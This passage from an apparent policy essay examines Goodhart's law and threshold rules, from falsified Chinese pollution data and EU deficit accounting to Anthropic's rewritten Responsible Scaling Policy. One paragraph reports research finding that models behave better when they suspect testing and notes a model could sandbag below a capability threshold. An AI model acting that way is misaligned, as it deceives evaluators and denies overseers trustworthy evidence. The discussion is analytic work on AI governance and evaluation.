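This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, depending on which deposits are included, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any steady pattern in past figures "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it to control something.

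He meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. He also accepts that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway.

Goodhart's law can hold even if nobody cheats. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April may predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

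Goodhart described only a tendency, but people often quote a stronger version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. How far an indicator deteriorates depends on how people can manipulate it. Suppose the nursery loses a day's fee for every child it sends home. The nursery or the parents could then get round the 38°C rule in four ways.

| Route | At the nursery | Is the recorded temperature accurate? |
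|---|---|---|
| Falsifying the number | A member of staff reads 38.2°C and writes 37.9°C | No |
| Changing behaviour only where it is measured | Parents give the child paracetamol just before arrival | Yes, for an hour or two |
| Redefining what counts | The head teacher decides that readings from an ear thermometer should have half a degree taken off | Yes, under the new definition |
| Declining to measure or declare | Staff wave through a child who looks flushed | There is no record |

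### Falsified readings

China began publishing a daily air pollution index for major cities in 2000 and called any day with an index of 100 or below a "blue sky day". From 2003, a city needed at least 80% blue sky days in a year, among other things, to win a national award for environmental protection. The cutoff rose to 85% in 2007.

Accurate records should contain about as many days just below 100 as just above it, because nothing in the weather or traffic changes abruptly at that number. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* reports a significant break at 100 in the official figures of 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) found dubious readings that produced such a break in about half of the cities they studied. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated that manipulation produced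 between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue sky days each year.

A break at 100 could mean that officials falsified readings, or that cities heading for 101 closed some factories for the afternoon. Better evidence of falsification came when China automated its monitoring stations, which made it harder for local officials to alter the readings. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, just before and after the change at 654 stations. Reported pollution immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Cities automated on different days, so bad weather cannot explain the jump.

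*Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) estimates that reported pollution rose after automation in more than 70% of the 123 cities, although the increase was statistically significant in only 33. Better instruments could explain some of the increase, but not why earlier readings had clustered just below 100. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the earlier, false figures.

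There is much less evidence that officials falsified figures in pandemic tier systems. In March 2021, Italian police put several health officials in Sicily under house arrest. TP24 (2021) reported allegations that they had changed the numbers of new cases and tests reported to the national authorities, to keep the island out of the "red zone" and so out of lockdown. Sicily's health chief, Ruggero Razza, resigned but denied wrongdoing, according to Malay Mail (2021). Italian newspapers said that a wiretap had recorded him discussing deaths with an official and saying, "Let's spread them around a bit." BlogSicilia reported that a court later lifted one official's suspension from public office. These are allegations about one region, and the fact that officials elsewhere had the same incentive does not show that they falsified figures.

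### Real changes in the wrong place

An accurate indicator can still mislead if people behave differently when or where someone is measuring. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) found from satellite data that air quality was significantly worse on the days between readings.

Governments that face limits on borrowing do something similar. *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) reviews research on American states with such limits. Some of these states made more use of public authorities that the limits did not cover, and others left more borrowing to local governments. In response to limits on spending, states moved money from the current budget to the investment budget, which the limits did not restrict.

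### Redefining the deficit

Von Hagen and Wolff's own study looks at 15 countries of the European Union. The rules for the euro limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of GDP and its total debt to 60%. Politicians and the press pay far more attention to the deficit, so governments have more reason to make that number look good. In principle, a government's debt should rise each year by the amount of its deficit. In practice there is a remainder, called the stock-flow adjustment:

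change in debt = recorded deficit + stock-flow adjustment

Suppose a government borrows 5 billion euros to cover the losses of a state railway. It should add the 5 billion to its deficit. If it instead records the payment as an investment in the railway's shares, its debt still rises by 5 billion but its deficit doesn't. The 5 billion goes into the stock-flow adjustment, which is the difference between the change in debt and the deficit. The accounting rules allow this only if the government expects a market return on its money, which is hard for anyone else to check.

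Some adjustments arise innocently from exchange rates or differences in timing, but these should roughly cancel out over the years and have no particular relation to the deficit. From 1980 to 1997, the correlation between adjustments and deficits was −0.03. From 1998 to 2003, when the EU's Stability and Growth Pact was in force, it was −0.53, meaning that countries with larger unexplained increases in debt tended to report smaller deficits. The finding held when von Hagen and Wolff left out countries such as Finland, which had large adjustments because it used budget surpluses to buy assets.

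They explain this with a model of a government that wants to borrow more than the limit allows. In simplified form,

hidden borrowing = a / (a + g) × (desired borrowing − recorded deficit)

where a is how much it hurts the government to borrow less than it wants, and g is how much it fears exposure. Suppose it wants to borrow 5% of GDP and reports a deficit of 3%. If a and g are equal, it hides 1% of GDP. If a recession makes a three times as large, it hides 1.5%. The data fit this prediction, because the negative relationship was much stronger for the part of the deficit that rises and falls with the economy.

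Governments can also get a definition changed by argument. In 1995 the German government took over 204 billion marks of debt, more than 6% of GDP, from the Treuhandanstalt, the agency that had held the companies of the former East Germany. The German statistical office wanted to count this sum in the deficit as well as the debt. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected, and the EU's statistical office agreed with him.

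Even a rule that people partly evade may restrain them more than no rule. Von Hagen and Wolff estimate that, leaving the adjustments aside, annual debt growth fell by almost three percentage points of GDP once the pact was in force. They credit the rules, though the economic growth of the late 1990s probably helped.

### Failing to declare

Officials can also leave an indicator unaltered but delay acknowledging what it means. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç, 2005) studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s and found that governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. Germany's COVID-19 case threshold also gave districts a reason to test fewer people.

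An AI developer faces the same incentive if crossing a capability threshold is expensive. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it, and the public could have been misled about the risk. Anthropic's admission is good evidence that the incentive existed because it is unflattering, though it also served as an argument for loosening the policy. It is not evidence that Anthropic ever concealed a crossing.

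The old policy's escape clause created a similar problem. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI points out that a company using such a clause has a reason to argue that its own model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

After the rewrite, crossing the research threshold had much milder consequences for Anthropic, and in November 2026 the company declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. This is consistent with the idea that milder consequences make a company readier to declare. However, it is a single case, and the declaration appeared in a securities filing, where a company risks being sued if it understates a danger. The case also shows a drawback of removing the incentive to hide, since the threshold now restrains the company much less.

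### Gaming AI thresholds by the other routes

So far there is no public evidence that a leading developer has falsified a dangerous-capability test. The other ways of manipulating an indicator are more plausible because they do not require anyone to lie.

Developers can train towards published tests. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* calls it "benchmaxxing" when companies prioritize high scores while their models lag in the underlying abilities. On tests of general ability, this makes a model look stronger than it is and produces false alarms. Training towards safety tests is more dangerous, because a developer could train a model to refuse the harmful requests on a published list without making it refuse similar requests worded differently. On tests of dangerous skills, a developer would benefit from low scores, though it would be awkward to market a model as excellent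 at biology while telling regulators that it knows little about the subject.

Models themselves can also undermine a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, found that models behaved better when they wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Until 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, with software that recognised an emissions test and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model may learn to do it in training without anyone intending it, so its developer could report misleading results in good faith. Good behaviour in a test has therefore become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A model could also stay under a capability threshold by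 performing below its real ability.

Companies may also arrange their work to fall outside a legal definition. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies slow down by moving computing power away from making models more capable. Each company would log and classify all its computing work and publish the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing without the agreement and 20% with it. A company could meet the lower figure on paper by labelling capability research as something else or by doing it on computers outside the count. Dean and Larsen worry most about these two methods because they can happen without explicit deception. For example, a manager classifying a borderline project can choose the convenient category and believe it is the right one.

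Developers could manipulate training compute in the same way, by planning a model to finish just under 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that number, but the company has asked for a lower threshold, so this seems to reflect efficiency rather than manipulation. The method that exposed the Chinese cities would be little use here because it needs thousands of readings to show a break at the threshold, and the leading developers release only a few dozen models a year.

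A company that writes its own rule can also change it openly. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that the February rewrite removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic published the change, so outsiders could see it and object, which they could not do with the altered air-quality readings, but anyone relying on the old threshold could no longer do so.

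### Defences

Independent measurement has the best record. Automated monitoring in China immediately reduced the scope for falsification without requiring local officials to become more honest. A second set of instruments can also expose misreporting. RT Magazine's *Local monitoring stations under-report air pollution in China* describes a study of five large cities that found significant differences between readings from local governments and from US embassies and consulates. The equivalent for AI would be an outside evaluator that runs its own tests and collects computing records directly from the machines. This would make false reporting harder, but a model that recognises tests may also recognise the outside evaluator's tests.

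Whether using several indicators makes a rule harder to game depends on how the rule combines them. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of gaming each of three indicators, and the attempts are independent. If the rule takes effect when any one indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to game all three, and its chance of success is 12.5%. If the rule requires all three to cross, as the World Bank's pandemic bonds did with their conditions, the developer has to game only one, and its chance is 87.5%. Letting any one indicator trigger the rule is safer but produces more false alarms. The attempts also may not be independent, because one trick could defeat several tests at once.

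Using several tests also makes a suspicious result easier to notice. Epoch AI observes that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across seemingly unrelated subjects. A model that did very well at everything except virology would therefore stand out. There could be an innocent explanation, such as the developer having removed virology from the training data as a precaution, but an evaluator would know to investigate the virology result.

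Keeping the tests secret prevents a developer from training a model to pass them, but it does not stop the model from detecting that it is being tested. A developer whose model fails a secret test also cannot easily check whether the result was fair. Secrecy becomes less effective over time, because a developer that sees enough results can work out roughly what the questions were.

Penalties raise g, the fear of exposure, in the formula for hidden borrowing. California's maximum fine of $1 million is small beside what a leading model earns, so under that formula it would deter little on its own. Dean and Larsen want companies to include the computing figures first in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then order extensive internal checks to make sure they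 were not lying. They accept that some executives might still deceive, and that staff might hide things from executives. Heavier penalties for false statements could also push companies towards vague definitions, which are harder to violate. A complementary approach is to reduce a, what a company loses by telling the truth, by punishing concealment much more severely than the crossing itself.

Auditors inside a company can find what outside tests miss, including tests that nobody ran and projects labeled to suit the company. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat their basic method of accounting for compute, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Nobody has tried the stronger auditing at a company with a strong reason to cheat. The February version of Anthropic's policy required outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, and GovAI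 concluded that the company would effectively be "grading its own homework".

Goodhart noted that authorities often want to show that their targets have been met, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. An auditor who depends on the company for fees or continued access has a similar reason to be lenient, so it matters who appoints and pays the auditor.

### Manipulating the person instead of the number

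Supporters of threshold rules can fairly reply that people manipulate discretionary decisions too. A company can lobby a minister, or brief officials on reassuring test results and leave out worrying ones. Greater Manchester's leaders bargained with the government for more than a week over their Covid restriction tier. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, it acted at least partly on information from another company.

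Discretion is also open to manipulation, as the reply says, but manipulation is easier to detect when the threshold is fixed. Researchers could expose the Chinese cities because they could look at the results below a fixed number, and von Hagen and Wolff could compare deficits with debts because European law defined both. Selective briefing rarely leaves a comparable record. If a minister decides case by case, nobody can calculate afterwards how far hospitality shifted the decision.

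Case-by-case judgment lets officials respond to manipulation in ways a fixed threshold does not. An official who suspects that a developer has trained its model to pass a test can request a different test the same day, while a legislature may need a year to amend a threshold. The developer also does not know in advance which result will matter most to the official, which makes it harder to prepare. These advantages depend on the official having independent information and staff who can assess it, since otherwise the official sees only what the developer chooses to show.

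Most safety frameworks allow a company to exercise discretion over its own model. The executives who want to release the model then judge the evidence, and they can persuade themselves that it is favourable without deceiving anyone else. A published threshold does not prevent this self-persuasion, but to get around the threshold they have to alter a result, change a definition or skip a test, and an auditor can look for each of these.

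## Why automatic rules are suspended or repealed

A legislature or company that writes a threshold rule can usually suspend or rewrite it. Sometimes the indicator has stopped being useful, which is roughly why the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England gave up their unemployment thresholds. Other rules are suspended or repealed because they are about to cost somebody a lot of money.

### Cheap to adopt, expensive to apply

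Suppose a legislature passes a law that will cut fees to 50,000 clinics by a total of $10 billion if health spending exceeds a ceiling. Its members see a 5% chance of that before the next election, so the expected cost is $500 million, or $10,000 a clinic, and they can take credit for prudence immediately. If spending does exceed the ceiling, each clinic stands to lose $200,000, while 100 million taxpayers stand to save $100 each. Clinic owners will hire lobbyists to avoid losing $200,000, but hardly any taxpayer will write a letter to save $100. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965.

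This problem differs from time inconsistency. In the flood-plain example, building the levees is the better choice once the houses are there. Here the legislature may drop the cut even if applying it would still be better for the country, because the people who would lose are organised, unlike those who would gain. Both problems can affect the same rule.

A rule is likely to survive if the people in charge lose less by applying it than by setting it aside. Its designers can therefore have it take effect early and in small steps, or make it harder to override.

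A pause in AI development is an extreme case of the same imbalance. The developer's investors, staff and customers know they would lose from it, while the people it might save from an attack don't know that it would save them, and if the pause works, they will never find out.

### Medicare's payment formula

In 1997 the US Congress adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula for the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays to doctors. The formula set a target for total spending on doctors' services. The target grew each year with doctors' costs, the number of patients, economic growth per person and changes in the law. If spending exceeded it, the formula reduced the fee for every service, by an adjustment of roughly

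0.75 × (this year's gap / this year's spending) + 0.33 × (total gap since 1996 / this year's spending)

where a gap is the target minus actual spending. The adjustment could not go below −7% or above +3%. Suppose spending is $100 billion, this year's target is $96 billion and doctors have overshot by $20 billion in total since 1996. The formula gives −9.6%, which the limit turns into −7%. If doctors' costs have risen by 2%, the fee changes by 1.02 × 0.93 − 1, a cut of about 5%.

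The economy was growing fast when Congress adopted Medicare's formula for paying doctors, and the formula raised their rates by about 5% in both 2000 and 2001. Congress let the first cut, also about 5%, take effect in 2002. It replaced the next, a 4.4% cut due in 2003, with a 1.6% rise, and overrode every later cut, passing 17 laws by the usual count.

The early overrides raised fees without raising the spending target, so the gap between spending and the target grew. Later ones instructed officials to calculate the following year's fees as if the override had never happened. Under that method, four skipped cuts of 5% become a single cut of about 19%. Doctors faced a cut of 21% in 2010 and 27% in 2012. They warned that they would stop seeing Medicare patients, and few members of Congress were willing to take that risk. When Congress missed a deadline in June 2010, the 21% cut took effect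 for a few weeks before Congress reversed it retroactively.

The rule also gave individual doctors no reason to economise, because a doctor who ordered fewer scans earned less and still got the same fee cut as everyone else.

Congress did not repeal the formula until April 2015, partly because the official budget forecasts included the cuts. Abolishing them therefore counted as new spending, at one point estimated at around $300 billion over ten years, while another short override looked cheap. The estimate fell by more than half when health spending slowed, and repeal then passed by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

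### The European Union's deficit procedure

Germany wanted strict enforcement of the EU's 3% limit on deficits, and in 1995 its finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed automatic fines. The other governments insisted that finance ministers vote at each stage, and the Stability and Growth Pact, adopted in 1997, required those votes. A country that ignored its warnings would have to deposit 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which its deficit exceeded 3%, up to a total of 0.5% of GDP. If the deficit persisted for two more years, the deposit would become a fine.

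By 2003 Germany and France were well over the limit. Germany's deficit was about 4%, so its deposit would have been 0.3% of GDP, or more than 6 billion euros. In November the European Commission, the EU's executive body, asked the ministers to give both countries formal notice, the last step before the deposit.

On November 25, 2003, EU finance ministers refused to move France and Germany to the next stage of the excessive deficit procedure. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and with Italy and several smaller countries they blocked the two-thirds majority that the Commission needed. The ministers then put the procedure on hold and accepted promises from both governments to bring their deficits below 3% of GDP by 2005, a deadline Germany missed.

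The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court ruled that the ministers did not have to reach a majority for the next step, but could not suspend the procedure by adopting a text of their own. The governments amended the pact in 2005 to allow more time and accept more reasons for non-compliance. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal had missed their targets, the EU set their fines at zero.

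The ministers had an economic case, since Germany's economy was stagnant in 2003 and deep spending cuts would probably have made things worse. Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called the pact "stupid" the year before for being so rigid. But a better rule would have allowed for a weak economy in advance, for every country, whereas the ministers made an exception only when two of the largest members needed one.

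### Gramm–Rudman–Hollings and the Swiss debt brake

The US Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985 set federal deficit targets that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit more than $10 billion above the year's target, automatic cuts would apply to defence and many domestic programmes. Congress exempted the most popular programmes, such as Social Security pensions, so the rest would face larger cuts. In 1987 it postponed the zero-deficit target to 1993. By 1990 a slowing economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks had pushed the deficit so far above the target that the act required cuts of about a third in the programmes it covered. Congress abandoned the targets that autumn. It replaced them with limits on annual spending and the cost of new laws, which it controlled directly, and these limits held reasonably well until the budget moved into surplus in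 the late 1990s.

Switzerland's rule has lasted much longer. Voters approved the "debt brake" in December 2001, with 85% in favour, and it has applied to the federal budget since 2003. Each year it sets

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend output / actual output)

With revenue of 80 billion francs and output 2% below trend, the spending ceiling is about 81.6 billion, so the government may run a deficit of 1.6 billion. With output 2% above trend, the ceiling is about 78.4 billion and the government must run a surplus. Overspending goes into an account that parliament must rebalance in later years.

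Switzerland's debt brake lets parliament raise the federal spending ceiling in an emergency if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees, but parliament must then make up the extra spending, normally within six years. It used this escape clause during the Covid-19 pandemic and later gave itself until 2035 to repay. It had also phased the rule in over several years, because weak revenue in 2003 would otherwise have forced abrupt cuts. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to 97 billion in 2019.

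| Rule | What applying it required | Who could set it aside | What setting it aside involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare formula | Fee cuts of 21% to 27% by 2010–2012 | Congress | An ordinary law, usually with savings elsewhere |
| EU deficit procedure | Formal notice, then a deposit of billions of euros | Finance ministers, including those of the other offender | Blocking a two-thirds majority |
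| Gramm–Rudman–Hollings | Cuts of about a third in one year | Congress | An ordinary law |
| Swiss debt brake | A slightly higher or lower ceiling every year | Parliament for an emergency, voters for good | A larger majority and repayment, or a national vote |

The Swiss rule takes effect every year, so ministers get used to it and a large bill is less likely to build up. It also loosens automatically in a recession, when the pressure to suspend a rigid rule is greatest. The escape clause lets parliament deal with a real emergency without abolishing the rule, and the repayment requirement discourages parliament from using the clause for ordinary purposes. The brake is in the constitution, so parliament cannot remove it without asking the voters.

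One success is not enough to show which of these features mattered. Switzerland also had steady growth and falling interest rates for most of the period, and a rule with 85% support might have survived with a worse design. The Medicare formula is a useful comparison because it also carried overspending forward from year to year. Congress let the unpaid amount grow until nobody would pay it, but the Swiss parliament dealt with most of its unpaid amount while it was still small.

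### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment required little of the company when it was first made in 2023, because the higher thresholds were a long way off and the safeguards for them were largely undefined.

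Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause, whose history GovAI traces in a footnote. The first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second, from October 2024, was much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate the risk.

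By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the next threshold for AI research capability. On February 10, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped both that threshold and the implied commitment to pause.

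In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons for the change, which it says had together created a structural problem. Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade others that the risk was high, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. On the last point, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

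Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds an argument about competition. The combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits this situation had not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

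Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead in developing a model that could dramatically speed up research. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Both conditions depend on knowing what rivals have, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often not know. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if others did not follow, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it is far enough ahead.

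The competition argument is valid but incomplete. A pause by one company does little if a rival has an equally dangerous model a month later, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and the escape clause already dealt with them. The main change was that the commitment was about to become a burden. It was also easier to change than a Medicare fee, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a new policy and the board could approve it after consulting the company's oversight trust.

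### Karnofsky's case for public goals

Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies, led the rewrite. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, so he has a large personal stake in the company, but his argument still has some merit.

Karnofsky thinks a company's policy should aim for the largest reduction in risk for a given commercial burden. The old policy set targets by considering in the abstract which safeguards would make the risk low, and sometimes nobody could reach those targets. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required safeguards in that time without a pause that might last for years. Staff therefore had to choose between trying to meet an impossible standard and doing work that would reduce risk.

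He thinks a target does the most good when it is ambitious but achievable. Version 3.0 therefore introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which the company grades itself. Anthropic calls these goals nonbinding and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to meet them. By April 2 it had met two of them, by launching several unconventional security projects and by writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were modest, though the company then replaced the first with more detailed ones.

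Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade anyone. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but they depend on the politics at the time and the evidence the company could show, and he has little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance. This argument for discretion is hard to refute, but a company that never intended to pause could also make it.

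### Broken trust

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Other critics recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and said that people had taken jobs there partly for that reason. They had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the "if-then" structure itself.

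Karnofsky replied that he had always presented a large voluntary pause as outside the policy's main aims, that his own writing had included escape clauses from the start, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. His published work supports the point about escape clauses. But Anthropic, his employer, issued the policy and had called it a public commitment. GovAI, which is more sympathetic to Anthropic than Mowshowitz is, agrees that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

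The critics' best point is that if the people who make a commitment can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient, they will pause only if they still want to. The published thresholds then predict the company's behaviour but do not constrain it. The same is true of the Roadmap, although Anthropic is open about it this time.

GovAI's researchers have a mixed view of the new policy. They were rather negative at first and became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and honoured it, but fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in exchange. The researchers preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought the company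 was likely to pause.

GovAI worried that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will cause less of a scandal. Other companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might also weaken them without offering anything in return. GovAI thought Anthropic could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. It added that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign hard for regulation, since only regulation would solve it.

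### A pause without a rule

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says the six-week delay applies to the model's release instead. According to Johnson, Amodei also wrote that the company had stopped general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. The company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

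The six-week pause supports Karnofsky's claim that a company without a binding rule can still stop. Nolan reports that no safety incident had triggered the decision, so Anthropic may have stopped earlier than a rule would have required. The pause is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if stopping were expensive, because six weeks is far shorter than the years the old policy might have demanded, and the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The pause plainly did not frighten investors, although one morning's trading proves little.

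The details also show a gap between what a company will do alone and what it wants the law to require. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Anthropic's push for legislation at least partly answers GovAI's complaint.

Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not name a measurement that would change his mind. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the policy does not require it.

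Anthropic has also kept adjusting the threshold for automated research. In April 2026 it clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold unless AI progress itself doubled. In July it excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic gives a reason for each change and concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define, but both changes removed ways the company might have crossed it.

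### Governments reverse themselves too

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the US government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. No known model had reached the 10^26 threshold. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

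The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. The order was also very easy to remove, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. The cost to developers does not explain the reversal very well, because filing a report is cheap. Later in 2025, after the order was revoked, California adopted the same 10^26 threshold in SB 53. Less than a year and a half after ending the reporting requirement, the same administration set up a voluntary framework for examining the most advanced models before release.

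Changing the EU's AI Act takes agreement between the European Parliament and the member governments. The duties for general-purpose models, including those trained with more than 10^25 operations, began to apply in August 2025 as planned. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due a year later. As that date approached, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

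The Commission justified the proposal by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. They were, and enforcing a duty that nobody knew how to meet would have achieved little. But the proposal also fits the pattern of the Medicare cuts, in which the firms with the most to lose became active as the deadline approached. The proposal left the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models unchanged. The largest developers had less reason to fight that threshold, because crossing it only requires them to run tests, file reports and take security measures.

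### What a reversed rule leaves behind

A rule can do some good even if nobody ever applies it in full. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, calculated that Congress paid for nearly all of its Medicare overrides after 2004 with savings elsewhere. Legislators might not have looked for those savings if they had not had automatic cuts to cancel.

Anthropic similarly says that under its old policy, the need to meet the ASL-3 standard made it develop increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky's explanation of why this took a rule is plausible. The company had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose legitimate questions they blocked, and get partners who sell the models to use them too. These jobs belonged to different departments with other priorities,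 and a published requirement gave them all the same deadline.

A company discarding half of a policy has a reason to praise the other half, so this testimony needs some support. Karnofsky weakens his own case by saying he is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort and by calling the policy's effect on security mixed, because it drew attention to a few measures such as limits on outgoing data. OpenAI had comparable safeguards for biology by July 2025 under a framework that left its leaders more discretion, which suggests that a strict rule may not have been necessary. But OpenAI adopted its framework within months of Anthropic's, so it is not an independent comparison.

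Anthropic kept the classifiers because it had already built them when it rewrote the policy. Running them costs much less than building them did, and version 3.0 commits the company to maintaining protections at least as strong. The safeguards for the higher thresholds were only a promise, so little remained once the company withdrew it. A rule may therefore be more likely to leave a lasting benefit if it makes people build something before a threshold is reached than if it requires nothing until then.

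The reversal also damages trust in Anthropic, though this harm is harder to see. Rivals might have slowed down, or governments held off, because they believed Anthropic would keep its word, and they will be slower to believe its next promise. An employee who joined because of the 2023 commitment has good reason to discount the Roadmap until the company has met some goals that were expensive to meet.

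## Combining fixed triggers with judgment

Switzerland's debt brake has outlasted stricter budget rules partly because parliament may depart from it under demanding conditions. Bank regulators have worked under other combinations of rules and judgment since the early 1990s, and most of the AI proposals from the autumn of 2026 also combine the two. They differ in which parts they fix, who decides the rest, and what happens if that person does nothing.

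### Escape clauses with a price

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann asked how a government could have the credibility of a strict rule without its rigidity in a crisis. In her model, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss him, though using it does the government some harm. In ordinary times, that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissing him, so he can hold inflation down. In an extreme shock, the government would rather dismiss him than accept his policy. He foresees this and adjusts his policy just enough to keep his job.

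The earlier model of inflation shows how large the penalty for breaking a promise should be. In a normal year, a bank that everyone trusted could reduce its loss from 8 to 5.33 by breaking its promise of zero inflation, a gain of 2.67. If a recession took five points off output, breaking the promise would reduce the loss from 40.5 to 27, a gain of 13.5. With a penalty of 8, the bank would therefore keep its promise in a normal year and break it in a deep recession.

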